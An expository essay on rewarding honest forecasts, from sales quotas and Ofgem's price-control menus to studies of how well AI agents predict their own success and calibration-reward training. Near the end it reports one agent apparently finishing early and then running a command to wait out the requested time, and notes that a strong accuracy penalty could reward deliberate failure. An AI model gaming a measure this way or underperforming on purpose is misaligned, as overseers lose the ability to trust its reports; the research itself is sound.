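When a salesperson's forecast determines how much stock the company holds, as it often does, straight-line pay gives her a reason to forecast far too much. She cannot sell what the company doesn't have. If she earns $10 a sale, an extra unit with a 10% chance of selling is worth $1 to her on average, and the company pays for it if it doesn't sell. Jensen argues that a manager on straight-line pay has no financial reason to lie about what she can do, but this holds only if her forecast does not affect her result.

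Lisa Scheele writes in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* that companies' demand forecasts are often systematically too high, and that pay can be one reason. Song and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Scheele and others of a global drug company whose sales forecasts, which it used to plan its stock each month, were on average 16.2% too high. The company paid a bonus for sales but not for accuracy. Song and colleagues also cite a study of the clothing chain Zara, where store managers whose pay depended on total sales often ordered more than they needed, especially when they expected the warehouse to ration supplies. Neither company had a comparison group on different pay, and some of the excess may have been due to optimism.

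A forecast bonus reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the salesperson thinks any demand from 50 to 150 units is equally likely, and the company stocks exactly what she forecasts. Under Gonik's formula, an extra unit in the forecast earns her $10 if there is a customer for it and costs her $5 if there isn't. She raises her forecast until the chance of a customer for the next unit falls to one in three, at about 117 units. On a plain commission she would forecast 150. The company could bring her forecast closer to her median of 100 by holding reserve stock above it, since she would have less need to exaggerate to secure stock.

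Jensen's answer is to measure people by profit after the cost of capital, since a salesperson whose pay falls with every unsold unit has little reason to ask for too many. This should work for the head of a business unit that has its own accounts. It is harder for an individual salesperson, because the company would have to decide how much of the unsold stock was her fault. The simplest way may be to compare her sales with her forecast, which would again penalize forecast error.

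### Who uses such schemes now

Chen notes that business schools often teach variations of the Gonik story, but there seems to be no survey of how many companies have adopted his scheme. Companies do ask salespeople to help set their own targets. *The Force Is with You* (2010), an article in the trade magazine *Selling Power*, describes a Sony division whose salespeople had resented arbitrary annual goals. The division gave them a say in their targets and began paying from the first dollar of sales, where it had previously paid nothing below 90% of the goal. Its sales manager said they could now forecast much more accurately, but he gave no figures. The article mentions no penalty for inaccurate forecasts, so salespeople could presumably still ask for easy targets.

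Some companies have instead abandoned budgets. Jensen lists more than a dozen, mostly Scandinavian, that had done so or were in the process, including IKEA, Volvo Cars and the Swedish bank Svenska Handelsbanken, which gave them up in 1970. Bogsnes (2018), in *The Individual Bonus*, goes further than Jensen and argues against individual bonuses of any kind. Bogsnes, who advocates Beyond Budgeting, a movement to manage companies without annual budgets, points out that Handelsbanken has had no trouble recruiting. This is some reassurance that good people won't leave a company that drops bonuses, but it is not evidence of how well the bank's staff forecast.

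## Contract menus in utility regulation and public procurement

A company can drop its budgets, as Handelsbanken did, but a regulator that controls a monopoly's prices has to decide in advance how much the monopoly may charge. Britain's electricity distribution companies own the local wires, and their customers can't switch to another network. Every few years the energy regulator, Ofgem, estimates what each company needs to spend and lets it recover roughly that amount through bills.

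The company knows its costs better than Ofgem does. Suppose it expects to spend £90 million and persuades Ofgem to allow £100 million. Ofgem lets companies keep part of whatever they save to encourage them to economize. If that share is 60%, the exaggeration earns the company £6 million. Ofgem could remove the incentive to exaggerate by cutting the share to zero, but the company would then have little reason to economize.

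Here the forecast (F) and the result (A) are amounts of spending, so a lower result is better and an agent creates slack by forecasting too high.

### How Ofgem's menu worked

Ofgem introduced its menu in the 2004 review and later called it the Information Quality Incentive. UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the south-east, has said that Ofgem valued the menu because it let the regulator rely more on companies' forecasts and less on its own or consultants' views.

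Ofgem published a full set of terms for the eight-year price control that began in April 2015. They appear in the Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling on an appeal by British Gas, which pays the network companies' charges and passes them on to its customers. Ofgem first made its own estimate of what an efficient company would spend, the benchmark, which served as the tentative target. The company's forecast, as a percentage of the benchmark, then determined three things:

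1. **The share.** This is the part of any underspending that the company keeps and the part of any overspending that it bears. It was 60% for a company that forecast exactly the benchmark, 65% for one that forecast 10% less and 55% for one that forecast 10% more.
2. **The allowance.** Ofgem gave its benchmark a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%. With a benchmark of £100 million and a forecast of £110 million, the allowance was £102.5 million.
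3. **The upfront payment.** A company with a benchmark of £100 million received £3.1 million if it forecast £90 million and £1.7 million if it forecast £100 million. If it forecast £130 million, it paid £3.9 million.

The company's gain or loss, compared with simply earning its cost of capital, was

upfront payment + share × (allowance − A)

Part of the resulting matrix is below, in millions of pounds, for a benchmark of £100 million.

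| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |
| 130 | −18.1 | −16.3 | −15.1 | −14.3 | −14.1 |

The company's best result in each row is where its forecast equals its spending. A company that will spend £110 million does best by forecasting that amount, although it still loses £4.1 million. The results in each column fall from top to bottom, so the company gains by spending less, whatever it has forecast.

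The upfront payment makes an honest forecast more profitable than an inflated one. Without it, a company that expects to spend £100 million would forecast £130 million, receive an allowance of £107.5 million and keep 45% of the unspent £7.5 million, or £3.4 million. An honest forecast would earn it nothing. The £3.9 million penalty for the high forecast exceeds that gain.

With a benchmark of £100 million, the loss from a wrong forecast, in millions of pounds, is the square of the error in millions divided by 400. A company loses £0.25 million if its forecast is wrong by £10 million and £1 million if it is wrong by £20 million. Each column is a straight-line contract, so a company that is unsure of its costs does best to forecast the average cost it expects.

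### What the companies forecast

One group of companies, Western Power Distribution, never faced this menu. Ofgem settled with it early because of the quality of its plan, according to *RIIO-ED1*, Ofgem's final decision for the other ten companies. The group received an upfront reward of 2.5% of spending and a 70% share of any savings.

The remaining companies belonged to five groups, all of which forecast more than Ofgem's benchmark.

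| Company group | Forecast, as % of benchmark | Gain or loss if it spends its forecast | Gain if it spends the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity North West | 103.8 | −£9.5m | £30.4m |
| SSE | 107.1 | −£81.8m | £54.4m |
| Northern Powergrid | 109.9 | −£115.2m | £43.1m |
| SP Energy Networks | 113.0 | −£175.1m | £40.7m |
| UK Power Networks | 113.4 | −£344.6m | £75.3m |

If these forecasts were honest, the five groups expected to lose about £726 million between them. They may have forecast honestly and thought Ofgem's benchmark too low, or they may have expected to spend less than they said. The gaps between forecasts and benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because Ofgem's estimate could also have been wrong.

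Ofgem used menus for gas distribution and for gas and electricity transmission. In its 2018 workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions*, Ofgem compared companies' original forecasts with what they expected to have spent by the end of the period. The forecasts were too high by 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and on whether Ofgem had settled early with the company, and Ofgem called the excess systematic.

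Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could come from real efficiency gains. A 50% or 60% share of savings is supposed to encourage companies to find savings they hadn't foreseen, so a successful scheme would also leave spending somewhat below forecast. But companies should have included any savings they expected in their forecasts. Luck would have been a more plausible explanation if some companies had overspent and others had underspent. There was also no similar group of companies without a menu for comparison, so forecasts might have been even higher without one.

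### Small penalties

The penalty for exaggerating was small compared with the sums involved. In an example from Ofgem's slides on the gas distribution menu, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned £12.1 million. It would have earned £12.4 million with an accurate forecast, so the £20 million error cost it £0.3 million. Ofgem drew up a stricter menu in which the same error would have cost £2 million, but a relatively small disagreement with Ofgem's own estimate could then have brought a severe upfront penalty.

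A company that doubts its own forecast, or whose board worries about overspending, could easily decide that a more comfortable figure is worth £0.3 million. All these schemes give only a weak incentive close to the best forecast, but a menu has a further difficulty when the principal uses the forecasts to set the benchmark.

### When the forecast moves the benchmark

The matrix rewards honest forecasts only if a company's forecast does not affect its benchmark. Ofgem set the benchmark by comparing the companies' own submissions and aiming for the level of the most efficient quarter, so a company's forecast could affect the benchmark. Under the 2015 terms, raising a £100 million benchmark by £1 million earns an honest company about £0.6 million.

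A company that expects to spend £100 million but forecasts £110 million loses £0.25 million for the error. It still gains overall if the higher forecast raises the benchmark by more than about £0.4 million. If every extra £1 million in the forecast raises the benchmark by £50,000, the company's most profitable forecast is about 6% above its expected spending.

It is hard to say how strong this influence was. The companies told the Competition and Markets Authority that they had cut £743 million from their plans in a second round, and that this led Ofgem to cut its estimate by £625 million. If that is right, the benchmark fell by 84p for every pound the companies collectively cut. One company acting alone would have moved it by much less, and a company far from the efficient quarter might not have moved it at all. But if the 84p were split evenly among the 14 companies in the comparison, each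 would have moved the benchmark by 6p for every pound it changed in its plan, which is enough to make a modest exaggeration profitable.

The companies offered the figures as evidence that the process saved customers money, and it may have done so. But because the benchmark depended on the companies' plans, it would also have risen if every company had added 10% to its forecast, and the menu would have revealed little of the increase.

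A regulator could avoid this by setting each company's benchmark using only other companies' data. The benchmarks would be somewhat less accurate, since there are few companies to compare, and large groups own several of them.

### Changing the terms after the forecasts were in

Ofgem originally said that a company that forecast and spent exactly the benchmark would earn only its cost of capital. After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem allowed less for rising input prices and assumed larger savings from smart grids. These changes removed about £750 million from the companies' allowances and left all ten companies' forecasts above the benchmark, so all ten faced an upfront penalty.

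Ofgem then relaxed the menu so that a company could forecast 2.9% above the benchmark and still break even, a change worth about £290 million to the companies. British Gas appealed, arguing that the companies had already written their plans, so the extra money could not improve them and would teach the companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that it had always meant to reward the companies with the best forecasts and that leaving them all with penalties would have damaged its credibility.

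The Competition and Markets Authority accepted that Ofgem could adjust the menu but found that Ofgem had gone too far. An approach based on the most efficient quarter of companies should have put four of the 14 below the cut-off for rewards, but Ofgem had put six there. The correction reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million over the eight years.

Ofgem's late change added the same amount, about 1.7% of the benchmark, to every column of the menu, so in theory each company's best forecast stayed the same. But the change was worth nearly seven times what a company lost by exaggerating its forecast by 10%, which cost it 0.25% of its benchmark. Companies could see that they had more to gain from arguing with Ofgem than from refining their forecasts.

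The companies also knew that Ofgem would review their costs again. A company that finds a lasting saving of £1 million a year soon after a review keeps about £0.6 million a year until the next one. If it finds the same saving just before a review and Ofgem lowers its benchmark by the full amount, it keeps almost nothing, so it has reason to wait until after the review. Comparing companies with each other weakens this ratchet effect, as peer-based targets do elsewhere. An eight-year control also gives most savings time to pay off, but Ofgem has since returned to five-year controls.

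### Why Ofgem gave it up

Ofgem dropped the menu for the second round of its RIIO (revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs) price controls, which began in 2021. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, Ofgem thought the menu had failed to prevent excessive forecasts and did not account for the quality of companies' plans apart from cost.

Complexity was another reason. The rule that gave the company's forecast a 25% weight in the allowance looked like a reward for forecasting high, and the upfront payment had to take that reward back. Ofgem's slides show two menus, with and without the rule, that pay the same amount in every case. Ofgem concluded that the rule only caused misunderstanding. A company that misread the menu might have exaggerated its forecast even though doing so lost it money.

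Ofgem considered keeping a simpler, stronger menu, but chose to change how it treated forecasts altogether. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) describes ways to take uncertain costs out of the forecast:

- where Ofgem knows the unit cost but not the quantity, the allowance rises and falls with the quantity
- where prices are uncertain, the allowance follows an index
- where both are uncertain, Ofgem can set the allowance later, once more is known

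These rules leave less for a company to exaggerate. They also give Ofgem less reason to pay for forecasts, because it no longer has to commit so early.

For the costs that remained, Ofgem replaced the menu with two tools. The first, a Business Plan Incentive, rewards or penalizes a company for the cost and quality of its plan. Under the proposals Utility Week described, a company could gain or lose at most 2% of its allowed spending, and rewards came from a shared pot, so each good plan reduced the reward for the others. The second was a share that depended on how well Ofgem could check the costs independently. In an example from Ofgem's slides, a company asks for £1 billion, of which Ofgem can check £600 million. Ofgem applies a 50% share to that part and zero to the rest, so the company's overall share is 30%. Oxera (2020), an economics consultancy, reported that Ofgem proposed a similar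 approach for electricity distribution.

Under this approach the regulator grades the company's forecast instead of using it to set the company's pay rule. This requires the regulator to know roughly what a good forecast would look like, and the menu was attractive because Ofgem didn't know that.

In the 2019 document, Ofgem also rejected paying companies to reveal opportunities to work together. It feared that companies would hide such opportunities until they were paid, and might even design inefficiencies into their plans.

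### After the menu

Ofgem has continued to cut what companies ask for. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations* puts the cut at 11.8% for electricity distribution in the price control from April 2023 to March 2028. The cuts in the other second-round controls were 11% for gas distribution and 21% for transmission.

Under the menu, the allowances of the ten electricity distribution companies were about 7% below their forecasts. A quarter of each allowance came from the forecast, so Ofgem's own benchmark was about 9% below the forecasts. That gap is a little smaller than the 11.8% after the menu ended, but it leaves out the four companies whose plans Ofgem accepted early. The size of the gap also depends on how demanding Ofgem is, so the figures can't show whether forecasts became more or less honest without the menu.

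The latest decision, Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), covers gas distribution and gas and electricity transmission from April 2026. According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, Ofgem allowed 85% of the spending that companies had asked for upfront, compared with 84% in the previous round. Its draft decision had allowed 74%, and the increase was perhaps because the companies supplied better evidence.

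The Business Plan Incentive still exists, and six of the eight companies earned a reward from it. Results ranged from a loss to a gain of 11.8 basis points (0.118 percentage points) of the return on equity. A company with £1 billion of equity would gain or lose up to £1.18 million a year. The direct reward for a good plan therefore remains small next to what a company can gain from a larger allowance.

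### Ofwat's version

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, also used menus in its 2009 and 2014 price reviews. For its 2019 review it adopted a simpler table, which Ofgem's slides reproduce as an option Ofgem was considering. Ofwat makes its own cost estimate, the company's forecast determines only the company's shares of underspending and overspending, and there is no upfront payment. The table below shows the company's gains and losses in millions of pounds when Ofwat's estimate is £100 million.

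| Actual spending | Forecast 80 | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −6.5 |

This table does not reward accuracy. A company that expects to spend £90 million does best by forecasting £80 million, or less if the table allows it. A company that expects to spend £100 million earns nothing whatever it forecasts, and one that expects to spend £110 million does equally well with any forecast up to £100 million. Ofgem described the table's purpose as encouraging ambition, whereas Ofgem's own menu had been meant to encourage accuracy.

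If companies believe that Ofwat will use their forecasts to set its estimate, they also have a reason to forecast high, because a low forecast may cost them money. The company that expects to spend £90 million gains £0.5 million from the table by forecasting £80 million instead of £90 million, but loses that gain if the lower forecast reduces Ofwat's estimate by about £0.8 million. Ofgem listed this effect as a point to consider. A company's best forecast under Ofwat's scheme therefore depends mostly on its guess about how the regulator will use the number, so the regulator can't easily work out from the forecast what the company really expects.

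### Defense and other government contracts

A government buying a new weapon or reactor has a similar problem but less to check the forecast against. Ofgem could compare 14 companies, whereas the government may want something nobody else has built.

Weitzman suggested using the Soviet bonus, with lower cost treated as higher output, for projects where the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. In such contracts the contractor often bears part of any overrun and keeps a smaller part of any saving, so it wants the initial estimate to be high. Suppose the tentative cost is £100 million and the fee is £5 million. Under Weitzman's scheme, the fee rises by 20p for each pound the contractor takes off the tentative cost in its forecast and by 14p for each pound it then spends below that forecast, and falls by 26p for each pound it spends above it. A contractor that expects to spend £90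 million earns £7 million if it forecasts that amount, and £6.4 million if it forecasts £100 million or £80 million.

These rates lead the contractor to forecast its median cost. Big projects tend to run over by more than they run under, so their average cost is higher than the median, and a defense ministry that added up honest forecasts would budget too little. The ministry whose factories' presses might break expected too much output for the same reason. Straight-line contracts like Ofgem's avoid this problem. The contractor also still has a reason to haggle over the tentative cost, because each £1 million added to it earns the contractor £200,000.

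Hildebrandt's comparison of Soviet bonuses with American contracts shows how widely the United States already paid for results. Between 1967 and 1970 a Defense Department group evaluated about $27 billion of contracts that tied profit to several measures of performance and cost. Performance incentives covered several billion dollars of work on the moon program. The police in Orange, California, were to get a 1% raise for every 3% fall in rape, robbery, burglary and car theft.

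These contracts paid for the result, and Hildebrandt worked out how large the payment should be. Suppose the contractor bears 20% of the development cost, and a more reliable engine would save the government $10 million in maintenance. The contract should then pay the contractor 20% of that saving, or $2 million. The contractor will improve the engine if its share of the cost is below $2 million. This happens when the total cost is below $10 million, which is also when the government wants the improvement.

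Hildebrandt proposed paying for the forecast as well, which turns the contract into the Soviet bonus, and the same rule applies. All three rates scale with the firm's share, so an official who doubles the share to 40% must also double the rates, or the firm will spend too little on performance. The proposal was theoretical, and Hildebrandt reported no trial of it.

Defense procurement later provided a practical case. In *Constructing Incentive Schemes for Government Contracts* (1992), Stefan Reichelstein, who had written with Osband on pay schemes that elicit information, described new incentive contracts for the German defense ministry. A ministry that buys a few large systems a year would need a long time to learn whether such contracts improve forecasts, because each project produces only one forecast and one result, often many years apart.

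## How well AI agents forecast their own success

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. Researchers can collect hundreds of an agent's forecasts and results in a few days, whereas a defense ministry may wait years to compare one contractor's forecast with the result. Researchers have mostly used programming tasks because automatic tests can show whether the agent succeeded.

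A user could act on such a forecast before, during or after the task. Suppose a programmer saves $50 worth of time if an agent fixes a bug, but spends $20 running the agent and checking its work whether or not it succeeds. She should delegate the bug if the agent's chance of success is above 40%. If the agent forecasts 73% but its real chance is 35%, she expects to gain $16.50 but loses $2.50 on average. While the agent is working, she could stop it or take over if its forecast falls. Afterwards, she could use the forecast to decide how closely to check the result.

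### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can be accurate in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated chances and actual frequencies. Discrimination means giving higher forecasts to the tasks the agent goes on to complete than to the ones it fails. A forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain every day, as in Brier's example, can be perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination.

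The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen task the agent completed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it failed, counting a tie as half. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if an agent forecasts 90% and 80% for two tasks it completes, and 85% and 70% for two it fails, the completed task has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

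This agent's average forecast is about 81%, although it completes only half the tasks. Subtracting 31 points from every forecast would correct the average but leave AUROC at 0.75. A user with enough past results can therefore correct a consistent overestimate this way, but not poor discrimination. Discrimination matters most if she can try only three of ten tasks, and calibration matters most if she is deciding whether to use the agent at all.

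An agent's average forecast can be nearly right by luck, even if its forecasts for individual tasks are poor. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked two agents how long they would take to rebuild various computer programs. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85. But it forecast about an hour and a half for most tasks, and its runs lasted from 10 to 177 minutes. GPT-5.5 also tended to forecast about the same time for every task, and it forecast 72 minutes on average but took 17.5.

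Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates the ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones from the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An agent may have the first without the second. A user needs the first to decide whether to delegate, and also needs the second to decide whether to stop an agent halfway. Studies can easily overrate the second, because failed attempts often run long. In recordings of a small model, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, while the model's own stated confidence, before any training, reached only 0.46 to 0.58.

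### Forecasts for 100 coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts at every stage of a task. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects. A solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. They tested three models, and a separate copy of each model made the forecasts:

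- **before the work**, it could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything
- **during the work**, it saw the attempt so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps
- **after the work**, it saw the finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct

In a variant of the last stage, the copy had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows average forecasts, with AUROC in parentheses.

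| Model | Tasks completed | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast in the table is at least 20 points too high. The Brier scores, for which lower is better, range from 0.26 to 0.77. An agent that said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than any of them.

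For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, even though the forecaster had less information. The difference may be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex largely overlap (0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the forecaster's confidence. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name of a setting was uncertain, and 82% after seeing a tidy solution that failed.

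Forecasts usually fell as agents worked. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But forecasts fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a user who stopped the agent whenever its forecast dropped would have ended successful attempts along with failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the second.

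The bug-finding instructions lowered the forecasts but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instructions did no better than subtracting a constant. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts gave much better calibration, but nearly all the corrected forecasts must have been close to 35%, because the ordinary ones barely distinguished successes from failures. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This would make their forecasts better at distinguishing successes from failures, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

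In this study one copy of a model judged another copy's work, so the ratings may reflect a bias toward the model's own solutions. Kaddour and colleagues tested for this on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions.

### Turning down work when failure is costly

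Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them solve the problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved a problem before forecasting, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

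Their second experiment tested whether models would turn down work they were likely to fail. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem. The model could decline a contract, but if it accepted, a correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Before deciding, it stated its chance of success, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. In Tan and colleagues' terms, each contract is a bet with a threshold of 50%. The model could solve half the problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

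GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as at the start, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective and was accepting about half by the fifth contract, so its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. It could already partly distinguish problems it would solve from those it would fail, but its early forecasts were so high that it accepted too many contracts. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

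The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated forecasts. Each accepted contracts when its confidence was above some threshold and declined them otherwise, and each behaved as if it disliked risk. Their bad decisions therefore came mainly from bad forecasts. Success was probably easier to forecast in this test than in ordinary work, because Barkan and colleagues used only problems that all the models had solved or all had failed.

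In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems. After each action, the model estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than after the first action in only four of the ten models.

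Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend, with Claude's forecasts falling during the work. This may be because they asked a separate copy of the model, which they had told to look for signs of confusion in the attempt, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work. The tasks and the versions of Claude also differed, so the two studies don't show which differences mattered.

### Do newer models forecast better?

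Newer models complete far more of these tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports success rates on SWE-bench Pro of 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast of 73% was 38 points too high for GPT-5.2-Codex but would be about 8 points too high for GPT-5.6 Sol. Overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks can therefore shrink without any improvement in forecasting.

On hard enough tasks, the gap between forecast and actual success is as wide as before. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved math problems in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 that were badly stated or that others or the model had already solved. The model's forecasts for the other 87 averaged 62%, and it solved nine (10%).

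| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were far too high as probabilities but useful for choosing problems. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, four (24%) were solved, compared with 7% of the rest. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes, some of them on related problems, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85.

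The way the model chose the list probably made the gap look worse. Some of its forecasts are too high and some too low, and a list of problems with high forecasts will include more of the overestimates. Users make a similar selection when they give an agent the tasks it seems most confident about.

Smaller models seem to be worse at forecasting their own success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chances of success before starting tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

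Claude Opus 5 is the clearest exception to overconfidence. In preliminary tests, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild a program without seeing its source code and then estimate their score from 0 to 100. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was also consistently too high, and it sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. On one large program, however, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70 when they had scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

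In some settings, newer models have also been better at judging afterwards whether they succeeded at a task. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to state their confidence as they finished a task in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for the ordinary reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since that study used SWE-bench Pro, which is harder. Models also do less well when failures are harder to see. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that use everyday apps, failed attempts often show no obvious errors, and the average AUROC was only 0.72.

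Zhang and colleagues raised that average to 0.86 by giving each model a record of its own results on similar tasks and combining its revised confidence with its past success rate. The record helped only when someone or something else had graded the past work. When the model graded its own work, the record was worse than one with no results, because the model had marked its confident mistakes as successes.

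Judging finished work remains difficult even for the latest models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that, as a reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong work and rejected 58% of the correct work. For yes-or-no verdicts, these rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for Astra, where 0.5 is chance. The figures are for reviewing rather than self-forecasting, but an agent that forecasts its success after finishing the work has to make much the same judgment.

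The older results therefore hold in part. Most newer models still overestimate their success, though how much varies widely by model and task. Their forecasts are often good enough to rank tasks by how likely they are to succeed. The agents in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) showed the same pattern when asked for their confidence in three ways.

### Forecasts without a reward

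Researchers did not reward the models for accurate forecasts in any of these measurements. Some instructions stressed accuracy. Barkan and colleagues warned the models that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake", and in the longer tasks said that the forecasts mattered more than the solutions. But the dollars in their contracts existed only in the text of the conversation. The measurements can't show whether the models were unable to forecast better or had no incentive to. However, training can improve such forecasts, as Hathidara found with a small model.

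These results also can't show how an agent would behave under a forecast bonus. Most of the agents forecast too high, but they had no target to beat. An agent that earned more for exceeding its forecast would have the same reason to forecast low as a factory manager who wants an easy target.

The researchers also did not test whether an agent would change its result to match its forecast. The closest evidence comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who also asked agents to work on tasks for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose records they reviewed, it appeared to finish the task early and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

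## Training AI models with rewards for accurate confidence

AI models may overrate their chances partly because their training never rewarded accurate forecasts. Developers can add such a reward through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and a checker, usually another program, scores each attempt. The trainer then adjusts the model to make behavior from high-scoring attempts slightly more likely and behavior from low-scoring ones slightly less likely. After many thousands of attempts, the model mostly behaves in ways that scored well.

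Training with rewards usually gives an AI model 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training favors guessing. If the model also states its confidence, that has no effect on its score. Rewarding accurate confidence makes the score depend on how well the stated confidence matches the result, like a bonus for accurate forecasts.

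| Forecast bonus | Training a model |
|---|---|
| Forecast (F) | Stated chance that the answer is right |
| Result (A) | 1 if the checker accepts the answer, 0 if not |
| Payment for the result | 1 point for success |
| Error penalty | k times the Brier score of the stated chance |

There is usually no tentative target for the model to negotiate. Points also cost the developer nothing, whereas a regulator or employer who offers a menu has to pay strong agents extra so that they don't pose as weak ones. The developer's main decision is the weight k, because a value above 1 can let the model earn more points by failing deliberately.

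### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) set k at 1. A right answer given with 90% confidence earned 0.99 and a wrong one lost 0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer earned 0.51 and a wrong one lost 0.09.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to reason, answer, comment on its own uncertainty and then state its confidence. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real doubt, they removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions, removed both from another third and left the rest intact. They trained the model separately on 15,000 math problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone.

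Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. Researchers sort the model's answers into ten groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 40% of them right, the error is 0.15.

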